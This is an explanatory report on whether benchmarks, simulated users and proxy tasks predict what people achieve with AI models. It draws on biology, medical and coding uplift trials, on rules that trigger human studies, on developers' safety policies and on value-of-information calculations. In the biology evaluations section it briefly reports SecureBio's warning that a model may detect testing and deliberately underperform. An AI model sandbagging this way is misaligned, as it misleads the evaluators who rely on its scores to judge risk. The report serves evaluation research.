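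Another possibility is that the benchmark measures different skills from those a novice needs. Experts write its questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to notice which facts matter, describe them and recognize a bad answer. Practical work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may also miss the ambiguity of everyday results, which is why OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data.

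A simpler explanation is that the models often gave bad advice, as the participants' conversations with them suggest. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of those conversations by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The analysts looked closely at a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. Of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several pieces, and their notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method.

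That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of those without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, bad advice could explain much of the missing benefit on this task.

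This explanation overlaps with the one about novices' skill at using AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the old mistakes. A benchmark of well-written questions would not show a model's weakness with vague questions or any later improvement.

### Novices answering biology questions

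The models' knowledge did carry over to novices when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices were correct about 5% of the time with only the internet and about 17% of the time with AI, which is about 3.4 times as often. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

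On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. AI helped novices outscore experts on questions about laboratory work, even though the same kind of models barely changed novices' success in the laboratory. The two studies had different participants and tasks, but they suggest that a test can show a large gain from AI because it leaves out the hardest part of the real work.

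Novices with AI still often did worse than the AI alone. On a test of molecular biology, for example, they scored 25.3% and the AI scored 49.2%. An evaluator who used the AI's score as a forecast would have predicted nearly twice the novices' actual score, even though both answered the same questions.

In one long virology exercise, AI didn't help. Everyone received the main scientific paper on the problem, and the group without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for the group with it. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed much of the need to search for information, which the AI would have been good at. In the formal model's terms, the paper increased the information overlap between the novices and the AI. A benchmark score for the AI would be the same whether or not people had the paper.

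The results depend on few people. Ten participants without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without AI. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. Some participants found published answers to two of the tests online.

### Members of the public with medical symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a larger trial with an even less encouraging result. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally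 use at home, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, average of three models | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with AI | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with AI did no better than the control group on either measure, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of being right there were about 1.8 times as high.

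The conversations show two reasons why the models' knowledge often didn't reach participants' final answers. First, GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, well below what the models achieved when they received the whole description. Participants often left out important details, and a small change in how they described their symptoms could change the advice. Second, many people who received a relevant suggestion didn't include it in their final answer. A supplier could reduce the first problem by training the model to ask better questions. The second depends more on how clearly the model presents its conclusions and on whether people can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

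Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, using a second AI that received the description, talked to the medical model as a patient would and gave a final answer. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. This is close to the 66% of real conversations in which GPT-4o mentioned one. The simulation may therefore have roughly captured how much is lost during the conversation, but not how often people fail to pick up what the model tells them.

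The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. It also tested laypeople who were imagining someone else's symptoms. Doctors would probably describe a case more completely, so the gap may be a different size for the hospital's clinicians.

### Where better scores did help users

Both trials compared AI with no AI. Studies that compare stronger models with weaker ones are more relevant to deciding whether to upgrade, and their results give more support to using benchmarks to predict what people achieve.

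In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar and colleagues had 243 programmers solve coding problems with seven models of different strength, using either a chat window or a tool that suggested code as they typed. Programmers whose models scored higher on coding benchmarks were generally more productive, but the gains weren't proportional to the differences in scores. The programmers' preferences didn't correlate with how much a model helped.

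The ChatBench data show a similar pattern for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o alone was right 9.7 percentage points more often than Llama-3.1-8b alone. People with GPT-4o were right 5.6 points more often than people with Llama, which is about 58% of the difference between the models. In METR's recent pilot, people also finished a coding task much faster with a stronger model.

But a model's better scores sometimes don't improve people's results at all. In Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, stronger models wrote much better reports by themselves, but the reports people wrote with their help got no better. The difference may depend on how easily people can check or copy the model's output. In the studies where people did improve, programmers could run code to see whether it worked, and people answering multiple-choice questions could copy the model's answer exactly.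 The participants in Merali's experiment had no such check on their reports. Only a handful of studies support this explanation, so it is a guess that needs testing.

### What a valid surrogate has to predict

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. A trial that waits to see whether patients die can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate, something quicker to observe, such as blood pressure. A surrogate can be closely related to the outcome and still mislead researchers about a treatment. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large trial in the late 1980s found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

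In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. Once you know a patient's result on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help you predict the outcome. For AI, this would mean that people do equally well with any two models that have the same benchmark score. That is unlikely to be exactly true, because one model may explain its answers more clearly or make mistakes that are easier to catch. Wang and Baiocchi point out that an algorithm affects a patient only through the clinician's decision, so a trial may find no benefit because the algorithm presents good advice in an unhelpful way. A benchmark that leaves out the clinician can't detect this problem with presentation.

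A more practical criterion is that changes in scores on a benchmark or with simulated users should predict changes in what people achieve. A correlation between the scores and what people achieve can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a hospital tests two versions of an assistant on easy, medium and hard cases.

| Cases | Old version alone | Clinicians with old version | New version alone | Clinicians with new version |
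|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 88% | 95% | 89% |
| Medium | 70% | 74% | 85% | 74% |
| Hard | 50% | 60% | 75% | 59% |
| Average | 70% | 74% | 85% | 74% |

With either version, the AI's accuracy is almost perfectly correlated with the clinicians' accuracy across cases, because the same cases are hard for both. But the upgrade raises the AI's accuracy by 15 points without changing the clinicians' accuracy. A study of only one version would have shown the strong correlation but not that the upgrade had no effect on the clinicians' accuracy.

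To check the practical criterion, an evaluator needs several past upgrades with both a benchmark result and a human study. The evaluator can then fit a line to the changes and see how far the individual upgrades fall from it. Suppose assisted accuracy rose by b points for each point on the benchmark, and the results of n upgrades typically differed from that line by σ points. The smallest benchmark gain from which the evaluator could confidently predict any improvement for people is roughly

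t × σ × √(1 + 1/n) / b

where t comes from standard statistical tables and is about 2.3 for ten upgrades. Medical statisticians call this the surrogate threshold effect. If b is 0.3, σ is 2 and n is 10, the benchmark has to rise by about 16 points. If σ is only 0.5, about 4 points are enough. A benchmark that tracks people's results on average may therefore be useful for judging large upgrades and useless for small ones.

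Few evaluators could do this calculation today because hardly anyone has run human studies of ten successive upgrades on the same task. Experiments that test many models at once, like Merali's and *The RealHumanEval*, are the closest substitute.

### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were much more successful than real people, even though the model had to hold a conversation with them instead of answering a complete question. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that current simulated users probably show too little of people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. They recommend benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick improvements to a design, and real participants for models that are close to release or for a first measurement in a new field.

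The result can also depend on which AI model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people from four countries who used an AI agent for online shopping support. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real people, simulated customers made the agent look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. An evaluator who changes both the simulated user and the assistant could credit the assistant with an improvement that came from the new simulated user.

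Researchers may be able to improve simulated users by training them on how people actually behave. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), who created ChatBench, trained one on their participants' conversations. This raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy by more than 0.20 on questions left out of the training. Like the correlation in the hospital's table, this one is across questions, so it doesn't show that the simulated user would correctly predict the effect of a new model. To find out, researchers would have to train it on conversations with some models and test its predictions on others.

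A simulated user can predict how much a better model helps people without being as fallible as a real user. Suppose simulated patients are right 61% of the time with the old model and 68% with the new one, while real people are right 33% and 40% of the time. The simulation overestimates accuracy by 28 points for both models but correctly predicts the 7-point gain from the upgrade. Bean and colleagues' results show that simulated patients can be badly wrong about how well people do, but the results are weaker evidence about whether simulated patients can be used to predict which of two models would help people more.

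The hospital has tested its current version with clinicians, so it can check whether simulated clinicians would have predicted those results. To check whether they also predict the difference in results between two models, it would need a second human study with a different model.

### Simplified tasks

Even a study with real people can fail to predict what people will achieve if the participants do a simplified task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Some participants judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help. Others saw the AI's explanation and predicted its answer, a task that researchers often use instead. Results on the substitute task didn't predict how people would do at the real one, and neither did participants' ratings of how much they trusted and liked the AI. The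 two tasks may need different skills, because someone can learn to predict an AI's answers without learning when those answers are wrong.

Studies often test whether people can plan a task instead of whether they can carry it out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a dangerous biological project with either a pre-release version of the Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. Comparing a new model with an existing one is the right way to judge how much risk it adds. But the trial included no laboratory work, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the others. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A small comparison of two models can't establish that, because it may miss a real difference and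 both models could help equally. The conclusion would need evidence that both groups' plans were poor in absolute terms.

Success on early steps can also be a poor predictor of finishing a task. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI were ahead on almost every intermediate step of assembling DNA but slightly behind in completing the task. The final difference was small enough to be chance, so the steps may still predict completion well. Active Site points out that researchers can detect a difference more easily on single tasks than on the whole sequence, because so few people finish everything. However, a single task is a less direct measure of what matters. A study with 150 people may have to rely on single tasks anyway, but its researchers should choose the steps beforehand and explain why success on them would lead to success overall.

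At the hospital, a study in which clinicians only choose between two diagnoses would be quicker than one in which they question the patient, order tests and decide on treatment. It could still show whether they recognize the AI's mistakes. But if the new version is better mainly at suggesting which test to order, the simpler study would miss most of its advantage.

### What biology evaluations can show

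SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks against the criticism that they don't measure what matters. It ranks four kinds of evidence about whether AI increases biological risk, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model, trials with people in real laboratories, and actual incidents. Tests of the model are the best evidence that researchers can practically collect for every release.

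A low benchmark score is stronger evidence than a high one, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge can't teach it to a novice. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, found that 19 people who used benchmarks in research, industry or policy took a similar view. A low score could stop them from using a model, but a high score wasn't enough to make them use it.

A low score is reassuring only if evaluators got the model's best performance. SecureBio warns that a model may do better with web search, further training or more careful instructions, and that it may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Wrongly concluding that a model is harmless could also do far more harm than a false alarm. Once models outscore experts, as they do on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark can no longer rule out much risk.

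A hospital can conclude from a low score that an assistant probably won't help its clinicians much, but not that the assistant is safe to install, because a weak model can mislead people who would have been right without it. In biosecurity, misleading users is less of a worry, so a low score supports broader conclusions.

SecureBio also proposes using each expensive trial to develop benchmark questions that researchers can run on every new model. Researchers would record how participants use AI, identify the advice that made them succeed or fail, and write questions that test for the same strengths and mistakes. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. This approach is more promising than writing harder questions about biology in general because it starts from what held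 real users back.

Rodriguez and colleagues identified mistakes that models made in the DNA task and checked whether newer models still make them. But novices would ask a newer model different questions, and fixing one mistake may only reveal the next obstacle. To find out whether these measures predict uplift, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models.

Rodriguez and colleagues think such a repeat could find greater uplift because the advice has improved. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, however, who gave their updated forecasts before this analysis came out, expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A repeat with about 75 people per group would be too small to reliably distinguish 7% from 11%. But if better advice doubled the success rate on the DNA task from 16% to 32%, as the most optimistic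 reading of the notebooks suggests, a trial of that size would have about a 65% chance of detecting the difference between the old and new models.

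## Rules that trigger a human study

Benchmarks and simulated users predict only roughly what people will achieve with a new model, but they may be good enough for the easier job of picking out which releases deserve a human study. To use them this way, an evaluator needs a trigger, a rule fixed in advance for which result or event starts a study. Without one, a hospital that has already paid for a new version, or a company that has announced a launch date, has a strong reason to decide that a study is unnecessary.

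### Kinds of trigger

The hospital could choose from five kinds of rule.

| Trigger | Possible rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Study any version that scores above 85% | Versions that may be good enough to decide alone | Changes in how clinicians use the advice |
| Jump in capability or compute | Study any version that gains ten points | Large upgrades | New mistakes in a version with a similar score |
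| New data type or tool | Study any version that can read scans or order tests | New kinds of advice, and changes in information overlap | Better or worse advice based on the same data |
| Incident | Start a study when a patient comes to harm after a clinician follows wrong advice | Problems that nobody thought to test for | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the AI |
| Calendar | Study the current version every January and July | Gradual changes in clinicians' reliance and skill | Anything that happens between the dates |

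The 85% comes from the earlier example, where the AI alone began to outperform clinicians using it once its accuracy reached about that level. A score is most useful as a trigger when an earlier human study has found such a threshold.

A rule that triggers a study when the model's score jumps should measure the jump from the last version the hospital studied. If the hospital instead compares each version with the one before, five updates that each add four points can raise the score by 20 points without triggering a study.

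Equal jumps may also represent unequal progress. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a person needs for the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

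When progress is steady, a rule that triggers a study after each jump in model capability works like a fixed schedule. The time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, a rule triggered by every tenfold rise would lead to about one study a year. The rule does better than a fixed schedule only when progress speeds up or slows down.

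Developers can use training compute as an early trigger because they know roughly how much they will use before training the model. The hospital often can't, since many suppliers don't publish the figure. Compute may also poorly predict what people achieve with a model. In Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, a compute trigger would have started studies of upgrades that made no measurable difference to the quality of people's work.

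New tools should be a separate trigger because a model's score may not reflect them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from the software around the models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An evaluator who tested only the models would have missed that improvement. New kinds of data can also change how much an AI helps clinicians without changing its score, as in the formal model.

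The hospital could also start a study whenever the share of the AI's findings that its clinicians reject changes as much as it did among the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed. This rule would work even if the supplier changed the model without telling anyone.

### What AI developers and the EU require

AI developers also have to decide which new models need closer testing, though their safety policies deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons rather than clinicians' decisions.

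AI companies' early rules relied on effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations after every twofold increase. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, set the figure at fourfold, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in its first framework, from May 2024. The companies had little evidence for choosing one figure over another, and all three have since dropped theirs.

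Anthropic's first policy also required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The first policy also called for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this margin and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its methods. A May 2025 version allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. These rules are no longer in force.

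The current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the AI. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic decides when these requirements apply.

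The policy does not require a human study, even for its threshold on uplift, which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to two of the thresholds since the previous report.

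Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an automated test result above a preset level can lead to a "deep dive", which may include a laboratory study with people but doesn't have to. OpenAI followed a similar sequence when it released its Astra model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached it. These evaluations concerned what Astra could do without a person guiding each step, so an uplift study would not have answered the question.

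The August announcement cited a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a second reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI then began rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since proposed that developers be required to produce safety documentation before continuing certain large training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. Moving a model from one of these stages to the next is a useful trigger for a human study because it is easy to recognize and happens before new people are exposed to the model.

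The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework use "early warning" evaluations. The company sets an alert level below the capability it is worried about, so it has time to respond. It doesn't commit to running a human study when a model reaches the alert level.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, developers of the most powerful models choose trigger points, such as dates, amounts of compute or new tools, for lighter tests, and carry out a full risk assessment before release. They generally have to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner after a serious incident or a major change in what a model can do. The Code includes human uplift studies among several suitable methods, but developers can comply without running one.

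### A trigger as a diagnostic test

A trigger should fire for most releases where a human study would change the evaluator's decision, and it should not fire when a study wouldn't change it.

Suppose 10 of 100 releases matter. The trigger catches 80% of these and also fires on 20% of the others.

| | Release matters | Release doesn't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 8 | 18 | 26 |
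| Trigger doesn't fire | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The evaluator runs 26 studies, of which 8 are warranted, and misses 2 releases that matter. More than two thirds of the studies change nothing, but 26 releases chosen at random would include only 2.6 that matter on average, so the trigger makes each study about three times as likely to be worthwhile.

The results depend heavily on how many releases matter. If only 5 of the 100 do, the same trigger starts 23 studies, 4 of them warranted. If 30 do, it starts 38, 24 of them warranted. A rule that works well in a field where upgrades often change decisions may therefore lead mostly to unwarranted studies where upgrades rarely do.

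An evaluator can make the trigger stricter or looser, for example by raising or lowering the benchmark score that sets it off.

| Rule | Share of important releases caught | Share of other releases that set it off | Studies | Important releases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 14 | 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 26 | 2 |
| Loose | 90% | 50% | 54 | 1 |
| Study everything | 100% | 100% | 100 | 0 |

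Moving from the strict rule to the middle one requires 12 more studies and catches 3 more important releases, or 4 studies for each. Moving from the middle rule to the loose one requires 28 more studies and catches only 1 more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed release would do and how much a study costs. An evaluator can compare the two by calculating the expected value of sample information.

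Combining triggers has a similar effect. Suppose the evaluator has two triggers, each as good as the one above, and their errors are independent. Running a study when either fires catches 96% of the important releases but takes 42 studies. Running one only when both fire takes 10 studies but catches 64%. Two medical benchmarks will tend to miss the same releases, so adding a second one helps less than in this example. A benchmark and an incident rule are more likely to miss different releases.

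A trigger's accuracy is hard to measure. An evaluator who studies only the releases that set it off will find the 18 unnecessary studies but not the 2 missed releases. To estimate the misses, the evaluator must also study some releases that did not set off the trigger, preferably chosen at random. Even then the evidence builds up slowly. If the evaluator studied 10 of the 74 and none mattered, as many as 17 of the 74 could still matter, at 95% confidence. One hospital will never see enough releases to do this, but a group of hospitals using the same assistant could share their results.

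### When every model passes

A trigger stops being useful once every new model gives the same result. Benchmark developers call this saturation, and it can lead to a study of every release or of none. If the hospital studies every version that scores above 85%, and all new versions do, it will run 100 studies to find the 10 releases that matter. If it studies every version that gains ten points, and its current version scores 92%, no new version can qualify.

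The first kind of failure has already happened in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Later models also beat the experts, so a rule that requires a human study whenever a model outscores experts would require one for each of these models.

The leading model got fewer than half of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test right, so an evaluator could still set a higher threshold. But the experts' score made the old threshold meaningful, and no comparable reference exists for a score of 60% or 80%. The biology trial found no clear benefit for novices from models that already outscored experts, so a sensible new threshold might be much higher than the old one. Researchers would need more human studies to find out where to set it.

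Software benchmarks have a similar problem. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that few tasks in its test suite were still too hard for the latest models. When a model completes almost every task, its measured horizon depends on a few very long ones and becomes very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A rule that calls for a study when the horizon doubles would have triggered one based on the best estimate. But if the 5-hour figure is treated as exact, the interval includes increases from 6% to thirteenfold.

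METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. For most of them, it estimated how long people would take instead of timing them, as Faisal notes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. People still do better than AI on some tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

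Tasks like this are not saturated, so a trigger based on them could keep working for longer. But METR has only a few of them, and staff have to grade the results. The grades are also coarse. Every model was "clearly below the bar" on the evaluation-design task a year ago, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. An evaluator could use such a change as a trigger but could not easily tell how much progress it represents.

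Replacing a saturated benchmark can cost almost as much as running a human study. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not including the cost of developing the tasks.

Anthropic responded to this difficulty by changing its trigger. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Comparing a model with an earlier one is easier than judging whether it has reached an absolute level of capability. A trigger based on comparison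 also applies more often, which is more practical for a written report than for a trial.

### A trial every six months

In February 2026, Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial, proposed running in-depth trials about every six months to check the benchmarks. Between trials, developers would keep testing every release with benchmarks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* summarizes the proposal.

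His main reason is that a trial started by a trigger will usually finish after the new model is released. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the biology trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, during which four frontier models came out. With a fixed calendar, researchers can recruit participants and get ethical approval before they know which models they will test.

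The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between Righetti's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks: about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on new models, but this is less of an advantage now that models beat most benchmarks within months. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. A permanent team could reuse tasks and procedures, and companies or government institutes could share the cost.

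Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial that is already running is cheap. Righetti suggests a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people and give them new models as these come out. However, each added model needs enough participants. The biology trial had only about a quarter of the people it needed to detect a doubling of the success rate, so adding a model with another group of the same size would probably not show whether that model was better than the last.

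Righetti's proposal applies only if a company can meaningfully reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. But a company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run it. In that case, or if a few months of harm would be unacceptable, the study has to come before the release.

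Those few months could become a year. The biology trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its results came out about six months later. If later trials took as long to report, and a model was released just after one trial began, the next trial would start six months later and its results would take another six. The hospital could shorten the wait by reporting early results to a safety committee. It should also check that its supplier will keep the old version available, because otherwise it can't reverse the upgrade. Even if the hospital can reverse it, clinicians may have lost skills by then, and some patients may already have been harmed.

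The timing problem also depends on when companies choose to release models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could keep up. A company that can delay a release to improve its safeguards could also delay one until a human study is finished.

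### Testing with people as a routine

Some researchers think that testing with people should be a normal part of evaluating AI, even when there is no warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence what developers build. If developers are judged mainly on what their models do alone, they will make models that replace people and have less reason to improve abilities that matter only in teamwork, such as asking good questions or expressing uncertainty. Running human studies only when a rule triggers them can't solve this problem, because human results would still be a rare exception. Kulveit and colleagues want developers to report each new model's usual scores together with how well people work with it.

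Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* makes a similar case for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together under set rules. The project describes the result of using model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computing the AI may use and L is the person's time in minutes. Setting L to zero gives AI-alone performance, and setting K to zero gives human-alone performance. Suppose clinicians using the old version are right 80% of the time if they spend 5 minutes on a case and 84% if they spend 10. With the new version, they are right 86% and 87% of the time. The upgrade adds 6 points for clinicians in a hurry but only 3 for those with more time. Each extra minute used to add 0.8 points and now adds 0.2, so the hospital might want clinicians to spend that time on other patients.

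Both groups of researchers accept that human studies cost more than benchmarks and propose ways to make them cheaper. The Stanford project suggests hiring online workers, holding competitions between human-AI teams, and randomly giving different models to people who already use AI at work. Kulveit and colleagues recommend shared testing platforms and point to medicine, where specialized companies recruit participants for clinical trials. As a first step, they propose having programmers fix real problems from open-source projects with and without AI. The programmers would also take a test without AI before and after this work, to show whether they had gained or lost skill.

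These methods suit programming better than medicine or laboratory biology, where participants are scarce and mistakes have serious consequences. There is little evidence yet of what routine testing would cost, and the Stanford project is still preparing its evaluations.

Since Kulveit and colleagues reserve real participants mainly for models close to release, their proposal in effect calls for a human study of every release. This covers every release that matters, but it may leave too few participants for each study. Suppose there are 100 releases and an evaluator can afford enough participants for 26 studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting an important change. Dividing the same participants among all 100 releases gives each study about a quarter as many and lowers its chance of detection to about 30%. The following figures assume that 10 of the releases matter and that studies of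 the other 90 give a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Plan | Important releases studied | Important releases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 large studies, chosen by the working trigger | 8 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 small studies, one for each release | 10 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 26 large studies, chosen at random because the trigger no longer selects | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

A working trigger detects twice as many important releases as routine testing does with the same participants. Routine testing detects more than a saturated trigger, but it also gives more false alarms. The fixed cost of setting up each study counts against routine testing, unless all the studies share the same tasks and platform.

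Routine testing would also give evaluators the data they need to design better triggers, because it covers many successive upgrades, including those no trigger would have selected. An evaluator with a limited budget could spend most of it on the releases that set off the trigger and keep some for small studies of a random sample of the other releases.

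## Calculating whether a study is worth its cost

A trigger can pick out the releases that most deserve a human study, but it can't show whether a study is worth its price. Value-of-information analysis can, by comparing the decision an evaluator would make now with the decisions it would make after seeing each possible result. The study is worth at most what the hospital expects to gain from changing its decision in response to the results. If the hospital would install the new version whatever the study found, the study has no value for that decision.

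Here, "value of information" means how much a study could improve the decision about which AI to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses the term for how much an AI's advice could improve a decision about a case.

### What certainty would be worth

Suppose the hospital makes 100,000 AI-assisted decisions a year and will use the version it chooses for one year. It converts everything it cares about, such as patients' health, clinicians' time and software fees, into dollars. Based on benchmark scores and past upgrades, it expects the new version to be worth $1 more per decision, with a standard deviation of $4. If this belief, the hospital's prior, follows a bell curve, there is a 40% chance that the new version is worse.

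Without a study, the hospital should switch, because it expects to gain $100,000. If it knew the true gain, it would switch only when the gain was positive. The new version has a 40% chance of being worse, by an average of $2.85 per case, so knowing the true gain would be worth about $115,000 over 100,000 cases.

This amount is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines as the expected value of eliminating all uncertainty. No study can be worth more than this for the decision in question. For N cases and a bell-curve prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

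EVPI = N × σ × Ψ(|μ|/σ)

Ψ(z) = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. Alban, Chick and Forster, in *Optimizing value-based clinical trials*, use the same function Ψ to design trials. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. For the hospital, |μ|/σ is 0.25 and Ψ is 0.2863, which again gives about $115,000.

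### What an actual study would be worth

A real study leaves some uncertainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is how much a particular study should improve the decision, before subtracting its cost. Suppose the hospital compares 200 cases handled with each version, and results vary from case to case with a standard deviation of $40. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 40²/200), or $4.

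The study's result is exactly as uncertain as the prior, so the hospital should give the two equal weight. If the study finds a gain of $7 per case, the hospital's estimate rises from $1 to $4. The hospital will keep the old version only if the study finds the new one worse by more than $1 per case, which has a 36% chance. When that happens, its revised estimate is an average loss of $1.93 per case from switching, so the study is worth about $70,000.

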